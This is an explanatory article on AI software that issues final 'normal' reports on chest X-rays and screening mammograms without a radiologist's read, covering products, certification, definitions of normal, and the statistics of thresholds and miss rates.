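# AI that reports normal chest X-rays and mammograms without a human read

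## What it means to report an exam as normal with no human read

Autonomous rule-out is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to issue the final "normal" report on a medical image that no clinician reads. In radiology, it now exists for two exams, the chest X-ray and the screening mammogram. Software scores each exam, reports those that look clearly free of disease as normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. A cleared exam is one that the software reports as normal, or would have reported as normal in a study where its results did not affect care. A referred exam is one that goes to a radiologist.

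### The two exams and the report

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat greyscale picture of the lungs, heart and ribs, taken from the front and often also from the side. Doctors request one for a cough, breathlessness, suspected pneumonia or possible lung cancer, and some health services also X-ray people without symptoms as a preventive check. England performs more than 7 million a year, about 2.2 million of them requested by primary care, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). A single radiologist normally reads each exam, though in Britain the reader is sometimes a radiographer with extra training.

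A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. Screening programmes invite women at regular intervals and call back those whose images look suspicious. Most European programmes require double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram independently. Some cancers are still found between a normal result and the next screening round. These interval cancers are one of the few ways a programme can find out what it missed in mammograms it reported as normal.

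The report interprets the image so that another doctor can act on it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that in British regulations, reporting means recording a clinical evaluation of the outcome and its implications, and that this evaluation depends on why the doctor asked for the image. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan (a more detailed X-ray exam that shows the body in slices) after a normal chest X-ray.

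Most patients have no further investigation after a normal report, so wrongly clearing an exam is much more serious than wrongly referring one. A radiologist who is referred a healthy person's exam spends a little time on it and usually finds nothing. If the software clears an exam that shows a tumour, no one reads the exam afterwards to catch the mistake.

### Why developers start with normal exams

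There are many normal exams and too few people to read them. Nash and colleagues put the shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. Under double reading, two people look at nearly all of these normal exams.

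Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that makes the chest X-ray system ChestLink, gives two further reasons for automating only normal reports. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, so there may be no agreed answer for the software to match. Radiologists also know the patient's history, whereas the software has only the image. ChestLink is therefore meant for X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. The first reason is a good one. The second also counts against automating normal reports, as the smoker's case shows, though it matters least when patients have no symptoms.

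How much work AI could remove depends heavily on who is having the X-ray. Hospital patients are often ill, so fewer of their X-rays are normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that 28% of 1,529 chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals were normal, in patients with a median age of 69. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same share, 28.7%, in two Dutch hospitals. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher share in Finnish primary care, 46% based on the original radiologists' reports and 48% after two radiologists looked again at disputed cases. Oxipit's own figure of "up to 80%" for primary care is a maximum rather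 than a typical value.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 1% to 20% for the share of preventive X-rays that show disease. Moscow's mayor, Sergey Sobyanin, said 99% of the city's fluorographies, chest X-rays used for mass screening, were normal.

Some of this spread comes from the word "normal", which has no standard definition for chest X-rays. In the Dutch study, another 19.9% of exams showed only clinically irrelevant findings, such as a medical device or calcium in the aorta. Counting those as normal would raise the share from 28.7% to almost 49%. The Finnish radiologists did count healed rib fractures and slight pleural thickening as normal. For Moscow, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological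 examinations*, under which exams with age-related changes or traces of old operations go to a radiologist. Every study needs a reference standard, the judgement or follow-up that decides whether an exam was truly normal. Two studies with different reference standards can give different figures for the same software on the same images.

### Who still looks at the image

Vendors use the word "autonomous" loosely, and with most AI in radiology a human still reads every exam. The oldest kind, computer-aided detection, has been on sale since the early 2000s. It marks where on the image the radiologist should look, but doesn't judge how suspicious the spot is. According to Vara, false alarms remained a problem for these programs. The radiologist reads the whole image whether or not the software marks anything.

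About ten years ago, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, made it practical for programs to grade suspicion as well. These programs label each finding with a level of suspicion or a category such as mass or calcification. Almost all current breast AI works this way. It runs while the radiologist reads the exam, so a radiologist still sees every exam.

Software can also reorder the worklist, the queue of exams waiting for a report, so that suspicious ones come up first. Radiologists or reporting radiographers still read every exam. Woznitza and colleagues tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays from primary care, by switching the reordering on for some days and off for others at five British hospital trusts. With reordering, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time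 to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly (44 days against 46).

*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a scheme that began at one Singapore clinic in January 2025. When the AI labels an X-ray normal, the family doctor may look at it and act on it at once. A radiologist still reports on the X-ray by the next day.

The remaining use makes the AI one of two readers. In Moscow, mammography double reading pairs the software with a radiologist, according to HealthManagement (2026), so one human instead of two looks at every exam. Chest X-rays normally get a single read, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* evaluated adding the software as a second reader. The software checks images after the radiologist has reported them, and another radiologist reviews those where it flags a possible oversight.

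Of these arrangements, only autonomous rule-out leaves some exams without a human reader. A human still reads the exams that the software refers. Under Vara's certificate, for instance, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram that the software does not clear.

The same product can be used in different arrangements, so its name is a poor guide to which one a hospital has. Vara offers its software as decision support, as an independent second reader and for autonomous triage, its term for autonomous rule-out. In the United States, the chest X-ray program red dot, from the British company behold.ai, is cleared only to alert radiologists to a suspected collapsed lung, and the clearance text on Innolitics excludes using it to rule that condition out. In Europe the same platform is certified to call chest X-rays normal. The evidence also has to match the use. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s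 first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara's large German study, PRAIM, tested AI as a support to double reading and did not test autonomous triage.

### Four numbers, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a hospital runs a rule-out system on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are truly normal and 600 show something abnormal. The figures in this table are invented.

| | AI clears | AI refers | Total |
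|---|---|---|---|
| Truly normal | 196 | 204 | 400 |
| Truly abnormal | 4 | 596 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal exams that the system refers, here 596 of 600, or 99.3%. Specificity is the share of normal exams that it clears, here 196 of 400, or 49%. The clearance rate is the share of all exams that it clears, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The miss rate among cleared exams is the share of them that contain a relevant finding, here 4 of 200, or 2%.

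Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of usefulness, because a system that referred every exam would score 100%. For a patient who receives an automated normal report, the relevant figure is the 2% rather than the sensitivity. The same four misses are 0.7% of the abnormal exams and 0.4% of all exams, so a vendor or a critic can make them sound more or less alarming by choosing the denominator.

Specificity and the clearance rate are just as easy to confuse. "The AI clears 49% of normal exams" sounds like half the work gone, but the radiologists in the example still read 800 exams out of 1,000. The two figures are linked by simple arithmetic:

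clearance rate = (specificity × share of exams that are normal) + ((1 − sensitivity) × share that are abnormal)

With high sensitivity the last term is tiny, and the clearance rate is then roughly the specificity multiplied by the share of normal exams. Take the same system, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, to a screening programme where 970 exams in 1,000 are normal. It now clears about 475 normal exams, and it misses an abnormal one only once in every 5,000 people screened. The clearance rate has risen from 20% to about 48%, and the miss rate among cleared exams has dropped from 2% to about 0.04%. The software is no better than before; fewer of the people are ill. (In practice sensitivity and specificity may shift as well, because disease in people without symptoms can be harder to see.)

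Published results show the same gap. In the Danish study, the software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays. The software also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, which brings its overall clearance rate to 8.5%. The review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues lists the Danish result as 28.0% in a column for the share of X-rays that the software sorted on its own, more than three times the true figure.

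Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested an AI on 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites. It had a specificity of 35% and called 20% of all exams normal. The study was a silent trial, in which researchers record the AI's output on live exams but nobody acts on it.

The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies between papers. Schalekamp and colleagues use it for the share of normal X-rays that the software identifies as normal, so the 53% sensitivity in their abstract is a specificity as defined above.

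All of these numbers depend on the software's operating point. The software gives each exam a suspicion score, and the operating point is the threshold below which it clears the exam. At a higher threshold, it clears more normal exams but also more abnormal ones.

### From 2020 to 2026

Eye care accepted diagnosis without a clinician's read before radiology did. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. For X-rays, the main steps have come in Europe and Russia. A medical device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union, and the manufacturer of this kind of software must first satisfy a notified body, a private organisation designated to assess medical devices for the mark.

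- **April 2020.** behold.ai announced a certificate for software that identifies normal chest X-rays, in the press release *behold.ai awarded CE Mark approval* (2020). The company believed it to be the world's first. British regulators still required a radiologist to review every decision the product made, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, so this was not yet autonomous rule-out in practice.
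- **2022.** Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which covers final normal reports on chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Oxipit expected the first clinical use in early 2023.
- **May 2024.** Moscow's outpatient clinics were due to start placing AI-written normal reports on chest X-rays directly in patients' records. Human reading did not stop at once. Under the plan set out in India Education Diary's *Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation*, specialists were to check the AI's reports within 48 hours until September, so that each patient received two.
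- **2 September 2026.** Vara (2026) announced the first CE certificate for reporting screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. It applies only to organised screening, and national guidelines decide whether a programme may use it. Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

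## From image to final report: how the software decides

### One chest X-ray through ChestLink

ChestLink can clear a chest X-ray only if the patient is at least 18 and the image is an erect posteroanterior view, according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues. For this view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. Children's X-rays therefore go to a radiologist, as do those taken in bed because the patient is too ill to stand. Leaving out bedside exams makes little difference because few of them are normal, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, and doctors mostly use them to monitor a known illness.

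When the Finnish researchers tested ChestLink, it could not yet analyse lateral (side) views, so they counted findings visible only from the side, such as some changes in the vertebrae, as insignificant. In the Danish study, ChestLink processed both frontal and side views but not the patient's earlier X-rays, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

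Oxipit has not explained publicly what ChestLink does with a poor image. The Finnish researchers removed rotated images, poor-quality images and those that cut off part of the lungs before running the software, so their results can't show whether it would have detected these problems. A hospital would want to know, because a tumour outside the image cannot raise any of the software's scores.

Software then checks each eligible image for 75 findings, from fluid around the lungs to tuberculosis. This software comes from ChestEye, an older Oxipit product that drafts reports for radiologists. *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a simple version of the rule, in which ChestLink writes a normal report if ChestEye finds none of the 75 and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist. Oxipit says the image is forwarded at the "slightest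 suspicion" of an abnormality.

That rule is incomplete, because software of this kind gives each finding a probability that is almost never exactly zero. Someone has to decide how low the probabilities must be for an image to count as normal. ChestLink may handle this like another Oxipit product, ChestEye Quality, the second reader in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. ChestEye Quality calculates a probability for each finding, but only some findings, such as a possible lung nodule or rib fracture, can trigger a review. Wear in the spine is one of the findings that cannot. Oxipit has not disclosed whether ChestLink also ignores some findings, whether each finding has its own threshold, or whether a separate model also judges the image as a whole.

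Schalekamp and colleagues used software from Lunit that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. It was not built to recognise normal X-rays, so the researchers defined "normality" as 100 minus the highest of the ten scores. If the highest score is 4, the normality is 96, and the exam counts as normal if 96 is above the chosen threshold. One high score is enough to refer an exam, but an abnormality outside the ten may not raise any score. The researchers suspect that this is why the software missed a mass at the root of a patient's left lung. The software checks for widening of the central chest only higher up.

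Lunit (2025) published a flow chart for a later version that adds a second step. The software first checks for 12 findings. If it detects none, a separate "normal flagging" engine decides whether the exam is a high-confidence normal, and only then does the software write a normal report. In principle, the second engine can prevent a normal report when an exam looks odd in a way the 12 findings do not cover.

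Checking for more findings makes the software more likely to flag a normal X-ray. Suppose each of 75 detectors raises a false alarm on 1% of normal X-rays, independently of the others. The chance that a normal X-ray passes all of them is 0.99^75, or about 47%, so more than half of normal exams would go to a radiologist. Real findings overlap, so the true figure would differ, but the calculation helps explain why such cautious software leaves most normal exams for humans.

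For a cleared exam, the automatic report in the Danish study would have read only "normal chest radiograph". ChestLink now belongs to Sectra, a Swedish company that makes software for storing and viewing medical images. According to Sectra's current listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink signs off this report itself. A referred exam joins the radiologist's worklist with a priority, and the viewing software marks any of the 75 findings on the image. In the Danish study 22% of the referred exams were normal, and in the Finnish study 37% were, although Oxipit expects radiologists to find that most referred patients are healthy.

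### Installing ChestLink at a new hospital

Before ChestLink reports on its own at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays, perhaps a couple of years' worth, and compares the results with the radiologists' reports. This gives an estimate of how many exams ChestLink could clear there. Staff also review each case where ChestLink and the radiologist disagreed. The estimate has to be local because the share of normal exams that ChestLink reports as normal varies between datasets. Keski-Filppula and colleagues report a range of 10% to 55% across roughly a million test X-rays.

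ChestLink then runs on live exams under supervision, a stage Oxipit describes in two ways. On its product page, Oxipit says the software runs in the background while staff compare its results with the radiologist's own reports. In its account of the certificate, Oxipit says ChestLink produces preliminary reports, which the hospital's staff and Oxipit's medical staff monitor. The two tests differ because a radiologist who has not seen the AI's result provides an independent check, while one who starts from a draft that reads "normal" may be inclined to agree with it.

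In the last stage, ChestLink issues final reports. A dashboard lets the hospital trace every exam the software has cleared, and the periodic audits continue. Oxipit gives no minimum length for the supervised stage and no pass mark for leaving it.

Comparing the software's results with the reports of the hospital's own radiologists also fails to reveal findings that both missed. One patient in the Danish study was a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. ChestLink and the radiologist both reported his X-ray as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia. RSNA illustrates four more of ChestLink's ten misses in that study, all minor findings, and the radiologists had reported those four as normal too. So at least half of the misses, including his, would not have shown up as disagreements. Auditors would have a better chance of finding such misses by giving a sample of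 the cleared exams to new readers or following patients up with CT.

### Does any hospital let it report unread?

Before getting its certificate in 2022, ChestLink ran under supervision at several pilot sites for more than a year and processed over 500,000 X-rays, according to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. The company said the certificate allowed those sites, which it did not name, to switch to autonomous reporting.

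No named hospital appears to have stated publicly that ChestLink issues reports there with no human read. One may have done so only in its own language, or may use the product without announcing it. The most detailed public account of a named site is about Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study that quotes the head of the hospital's imaging services, says ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them. It says Leiden "has not yet transitioned to fully autonomous reporting" because a doctor is legally required to validate a result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. Leiden is looking into whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a first check of the exams that ChestLink clears, which would save radiologists'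 time but would not be autonomous rule-out.

Other references to customers are vaguer. Oxipit's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* mentions a partnership with an unnamed British hospital trust and says Oxipit can set the degree of autonomy to local preference. When Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026, it said customers in several markets used Oxipit's products (Sectra, 2026). That statement covers the whole product range, including software for chest CT and for X-rays of bones and joints. Most of the products only assist radiologists.

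Sectra completed the purchase on 15 April 2026 and said it would develop ChestLink further. It did not disclose the price, part of which depends on commercial and regulatory milestones, and expected no material effect on its sales or operating profit that year. In its marketplace listing, Sectra recommends ChestLink to hospitals "already running the semi-autonomous workflow", which suggests that it expects customers to start with a human still involved. Unread reporting may be happening somewhere, but a certificate and a marketplace listing are poor evidence of it.

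### One mammogram through Vara's triage

Vara's autonomous triage is only for organised screening, so it does not cover a woman whose doctor sends her for a mammogram because of a lump.

Vara has published less than Oxipit about how its system reaches a decision, and the best description predates the 2026 certificate. It is the entry for Vara on Grand Challenge's *Vara* page, part of a catalogue of medical AI products. Vara supplied the details, and the page dates from March 2025. At that time the software started automatically once the machine had acquired the images. It took in the new mammogram, the woman's earlier images and her history, and then put the exam in one of three groups:

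- **Normal.** The AI was confident that there were no suspicious signs, and it filled in a normal report in advance for the human reader.
- **No classification.** The AI was not confident either way, so the radiologist read the exam without a verdict from it.
- **Safety net.** The AI was confident that the exam was highly suspicious. It raised an alert only if the radiologist had already rated the exam below 3 on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means no finding and 2 means a benign one.

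The 2026 certificate removes the human reader only from exams that the system classifies as "clearly normal". It covers ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays. Vara says its software analyses up to three earlier rounds of screening. A dense patch of breast tissue that has looked the same for three rounds is less worrying than one that has just appeared, and software needs the earlier images to tell them apart. ChestLink had no earlier images to compare in the Danish study.

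When Vara announced the certificate, it didn't give the threshold for "clearly normal" or the share of mammograms it expects to clear. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, sets the operating point separately for each site, so there is no single threshold, but a range would have been useful to any programme considering the product. Vara also didn't explain whether "clearly normal" is the same group as the older "normal" category or a stricter one, or what happens to a blurred mammogram or a woman's first mammogram, which has no earlier images for comparison.

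### What counts as normal

Radiologists and the researchers who test the software use "normal" in at least three ways, so Oxipit's standard, an X-ray that any radiologist would call normal, doesn't fully define the word. For example, whether a healed rib fracture counts as normal depends on which meaning is used. Such a fracture has left a slight bump in the bone and usually needs no treatment.

In the strictest sense, "normal" means that the image shows no finding at all. Plesner and colleagues used this definition in their 2023 Danish study and put X-rays with only trivial abnormalities in a separate category, "unremarkable". By that standard, software that reports an X-ray with a healed fracture as normal has made a mistake. One of ChestLink's recorded misses was a cervical rib, an extra rib at the base of the neck, in a 61-year-old woman.

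A looser meaning of "normal" is that the image shows nothing clinically relevant. RSNA defines "unremarkable" this way in its account of *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same Danish group of how many unremarkable X-rays an AI could clear. This definition depends on a list of irrelevant findings, and the lists differ. The Finnish radiologists accepted the clearing of an X-ray with a healed rib fracture, whereas Schalekamp and colleagues counted it as an error because they classed old rib fractures, along with an enlarged heart, as clinically relevant.

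The third meaning of "normal" is that nothing has changed since the last image. A healed fracture that was there two years ago is then normal for that patient. NICE, the British body that advises the health service on which technologies to use, records in its *Committee discussion* the view that comparison with earlier X-rays could help show whether a lung abnormality was of any concern. Nash and colleagues similarly say that after surgery, a doctor needs to know whether a change is expected and stable or needs urgent attention. Software that processes only the current X-ray cannot apply this definition.

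| Meaning of "normal" | Example | X-ray with only a healed rib fracture | If the AI clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding at all | Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | Abnormal | Error |
| Nothing clinically relevant | Keski-Filppula and colleagues | Normal | Correct |
| Nothing clinically relevant | Schalekamp and colleagues | Abnormal | Error |
| No change from before | A reader with the earlier X-rays | Normal if the healed fracture was there before | Correct if the healed fracture was there before |

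The same software can appear more than ten times safer depending on whose reading counts as correct. In the Finnish study, ChestLink cleared 1,701 exams. The original radiologists had described some abnormality in 156 of them, which would be a miss rate among cleared exams of about 9%. Two radiologists then re-read those 156 and judged that 147 showed only insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable findings. That left nine misses, or about 0.5%. Most of the downgrading seems reasonable for primary care, where the X-ray is meant to rule out treatable disease. But the two radiologists re-read only exams that ChestLink had cleared and the original radiologist had called abnormal, and Schalekamp and colleagues object that reviewing only the disagreements biased the result.

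In the Danish data, the miss rate among cleared exams also falls, from 7.7% to 0.8%, when only critical findings are counted, because nine of the ten misses were unremarkable findings.

A stable old finding can also make software look worse than it is. In the Dutch study, one of the four "urgent" findings that the AI missed was a small nodule that earlier CT scans had shown to be a harmless lymph node. The radiologists who set the reference standard did not have those scans, and two of the three called the nodule urgent. If they had seen the scans, they might well have agreed with the software.

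Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition, and manufacturers to disclose the criteria they used to develop and test their products. They are right to ask for disclosure even if settling the definition takes years. A hospital that buys ChestLink cannot tell from Oxipit's public descriptions whether the software cleared the Finnish rib fractures because it ignores healed fractures or because it failed to detect them. Ignoring them would be a design choice that the hospital could accept or reject, but failing to detect them would raise doubts about fresh fractures too. Either way, a report that reads only "normal chest radiograph" leaves no record of the fracture for the next doctor.

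### What the image cannot settle

A patient may need further tests even if his X-ray is normal by any definition. Suppose a lifelong smoker has a cough and weight loss, but his X-ray has not changed from the last one and would look normal to any radiologist. ChestLink clears it, and the report describes the image correctly. But the X-ray has not explained his symptoms, and a CT scan can show a tumour that an X-ray does not. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend a CT scan in the report, which software that works only from the image cannot do, however accurate it becomes.

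Clinical context also changes how a radiologist reads a faint shadow. One who knows that the patient is losing weight will look harder at a smudge near the top of the lung. In the Danish group's 2024 study, the AI's mistakes were often more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thought this was probably because radiologists "interpret findings based on the clinical scenario, which AI does not" (quoted in HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*).

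The Leiden hospital and Oxipit ran into the same difficulty when they first worked on full automatic reports. They found these premature because bringing the clinical context into the software's decisions was too complex. They then turned to sorting normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which is easier, though the smoker's case shows that context matters there too.

A hospital can deal with part of this outside the software. Nash and colleagues propose that the doctor who requested the X-ray can ask for a radiologist to review it after an automatic normal report, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues had a similar arrangement in mind. This works if the doctor already knows that a normal X-ray does not rule out cancer, so the patients most at risk are those whose doctor assumes that it does. A safer rule would check the request form first and send any X-ray requested for suspected cancer to a radiologist,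 whatever its score. Oxipit's published conditions cover the patient's age and the view but not the reason for the exam, so the hospital would probably have to build that filter itself. The filter would also lower the clearance rate, particularly in general practice, where doctors request many X-rays for a persistent cough.

Organised breast screening largely avoids this problem. Every woman has the exam for the same reason, so a human reader has less of an information advantage over the software. The reader may still know about an earlier cancer or a lump that the woman mentioned to the radiographer. Vara's 2025 catalogue entry lists patient history among the software's inputs, but Vara has not explained how much it affects the decision to clear a mammogram.

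## The trade between exams removed and findings missed

Raising the threshold makes rule-out software clear more exams, and a larger share of those exams contain a finding. Anyone who knows the software's sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold, and how many patients are ill, can calculate both effects.

### The same software in three settings

Let p be the prevalence, the share of exams that are truly abnormal, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The earlier formula for the clearance rate then takes a shorter form, and dividing its last term, the abnormal exams wrongly cleared, by the whole gives the miss rate among cleared exams:

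clearance rate = (1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)

miss rate among cleared exams = p × (1 − Se) ÷ clearance rate

The table applies these formulas to invented software with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%.

| Setting | Abnormal exams | Cleared, per 10,000 exams | Missed, per 10,000 exams | Clearance rate | Miss rate among cleared exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 70% | 1,570 | 70 | 15.7% | 4.5%, or 1 in 22 |
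| Primary-care clinic | 30% | 3,530 | 30 | 35.3% | 0.85%, or 1 in 118 |
| Screening programme | 1% | 4,951 | 1 | 49.5% | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,951 |

The AI clears fewer exams at the hospital than in the screening programme, and more of those clearances are wrong. In the screening programme, the clearance rate almost equals the specificity. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation when disease is very rare.

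The miss rates differ so much because patients start with different odds of being ill. Clearance multiplies those odds by (1 − Se) ÷ Sp, here 0.02, in every setting. A hospital patient starts at 7 to 3 and ends at about 1 to 21, while a screened person starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 1 to 4,950. A miss rate means little unless it is compared with the prevalence, because even if half of these screening exams were cleared at random, 99% of the cleared exams would be normal and the miss rate would be only 1%.

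These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both tend to vary with the patients being tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where disease is common typically has a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where disease is rare. Suppose that in the screening programme the sensitivity falls to 95% and the specificity rises to 60%. The clearance rate rises to 59%, but the miss rate among cleared exams also rises, from 1 in 4,951 to about 1 in 1,200, and the software misses one ill person in 20 instead of one in 100.

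Performance can also vary within a single programme. Mastrianni and colleagues analysed a commercial AI on mammograms from Stockholm. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the AI scores a random exam with cancer higher than a random exam without. The AUC was 0.953 in the least dense breasts and 0.859 in the densest. If a programme starts inviting younger women, who tend to have denser breasts, its old figures may no longer apply.

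### Choosing the threshold

To set a threshold, a developer runs the software on a calibration sample, a set of exams whose true status is known, and sorts the exams by score. The developer also picks a target, such as referring 98% of the abnormal exams, and then sets the threshold as high as possible while still meeting that target.

Schalekamp and colleagues tested two thresholds on the same Dutch hospital X-rays. One was the vendor's default, which Lunit had chosen for detecting abnormalities, and the other was a more conservative threshold of their own. The higher threshold missed more findings.

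| Among 1,670 X-rays | Conservative threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared exams | 314 | 753 |
| Share of normal exams cleared | 53% | 92% |
| Cleared with a clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Cleared with a clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Cleared with an urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Cleared with a critical finding | 0 | 0 |

At the conservative threshold, 4.8% of cleared exams contain a relevant or urgent finding, compared with 14.5% at the default. Switching from the conservative threshold to the default clears another 439 exams, and 94 of those (21%) contain such a finding. A hospital thinking of raising its threshold should look at the miss rate among the additional exams, because the overall rate also includes easier exams and understates the added risk.

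The clearance rate also depends on which exams are counted. The 314 exams removed at the conservative threshold are 18.8% of the X-rays the software analysed. Schalekamp and colleagues had excluded another 410, mostly bedside X-rays and X-rays of children, which would still need a radiologist. With those included, the conservative threshold removes 15.1% of the X-rays and the default threshold removes 36.2%.

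The Dutch researchers picked their conservative threshold on the same X-rays they used to measure its performance. With 1,191 abnormal exams in the sample, this probably made the result look only slightly better than it would on new X-rays. With a few dozen abnormal exams, the same practice can be badly misleading, as Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found in *TRUST* when they tested their thresholds on new cases.

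They used 5,997 screening exams from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 showed cancer. They chose each threshold on a fifth of the exams and applied it unchanged to the rest. That fifth contained only 30 cancers. Missing one would have meant a sensitivity of 96.7%, so their 98% target required a threshold that missed none. The version of their software with ordinary training fell short of 98% on the remaining 119 cancers, which means it missed at least three.

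A few misses should be expected, because a threshold of this kind is set at the lowest score among the 30 calibration cancers. If one new cancer from the same population is added, each of the 31 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a 1 in 31 chance of falling below the threshold. Among 119 new cancers, that gives nearly four misses on average and only about a 20% chance of none. More generally, a threshold that misses none of m abnormal exams in calibration will miss about one in m + 1 afterwards. The same arithmetic applies to Moscow's calibrated sensitivity of 1.0, so how well it predicts later sensitivity depends on how many abnormal exams were in the sample.

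Shafie and colleagues also tried to make the software better at rule-out. Their training method recalculates a provisional threshold on each pass through the training data and penalises any cancer that scores below it or just above it. On the Newfoundland exams, the version trained this way met the 98% target and cleared 19.7%. On a second dataset, from the United States and Australia, it cleared 14.3%, against 9.9% for the next best version, even though its AUC was the lowest of the five versions tested. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, but rule-out uses only the low end of the scale, where a few cancers with unusually low scores can make an otherwise good system perform poorly.

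The idea is sensible, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With 97 cancers in the second calibration sample, the 98% target allowed one miss, so the second-lowest-scoring cancer set each threshold. Another random split of the data might have reduced the gain or reversed it. All the versions were also weak by commercial standards, with AUCs around 0.72, so their clearance rates are a poor guide to what a product on the market could do.

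### How many exams it takes to show a low miss rate

Suppose a hospital checks 300 cleared exams and finds no misses. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to turn up in 300 exams. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a formula for this situation called the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. For 300 exams, that is about 1%.

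The rule comes from finding the highest miss rate at which seeing no misses would still be plausible. If the miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n exams is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

To support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 cleared exams, a hospital must check about 3,000 cleared exams and find no misses. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,750 exams, and if it finds two, about 6,300. Software that clears 20% of exams must process about 15,000 to clear 3,000. An expert must then read each of the 3,000, or someone must follow up the patient, to establish whether the software missed anything. Audits after a system goes live require the same numbers of exams.

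Even good software can fail a test of this size. If the true miss rate is 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the limit, 3,000 cleared exams will still contain at least one miss about 45% of the time. A hospital that wants a fair test should plan for more exams and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept.

Small studies can't estimate the rate of missed findings precisely. In the Danish hospital study, ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, one of which had a critical finding. That is a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3.6%.

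The Clopper–Pearson bound gives such limits for any number of misses, and Shafie and colleagues use a stricter 99% version. In the Newfoundland test, their best software cleared about 947 exams at the 98% target, with an upper bound of 0.70% on the share containing cancer. That bound corresponds to one missed cancer, so the observed rate was about 0.11%, less than a sixth of the bound. A bound of 0.70% is less impressive for ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of exams contain cancer, than for this test, where about 2.5% did. In an ordinary programme, clearing exams at random could come close to the same 0.70%.

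These limits all assume that the exams are independent. A screening mammogram usually has four images of the same woman, and counting them separately would make the sample look four times larger than it is, so Shafie and colleagues calculate the bound per exam. The limits also assume that the check finds every miss. If the second reader overlooks the same faint tumour as the software, the true miss rate could be higher than the limit calculated from 3,000 apparently clean exams.

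### Answering only when confident

In machine learning, rule-out is a case of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case on. The model's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those answers. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, selective risk falls as it passes on the cases it is least sure of.

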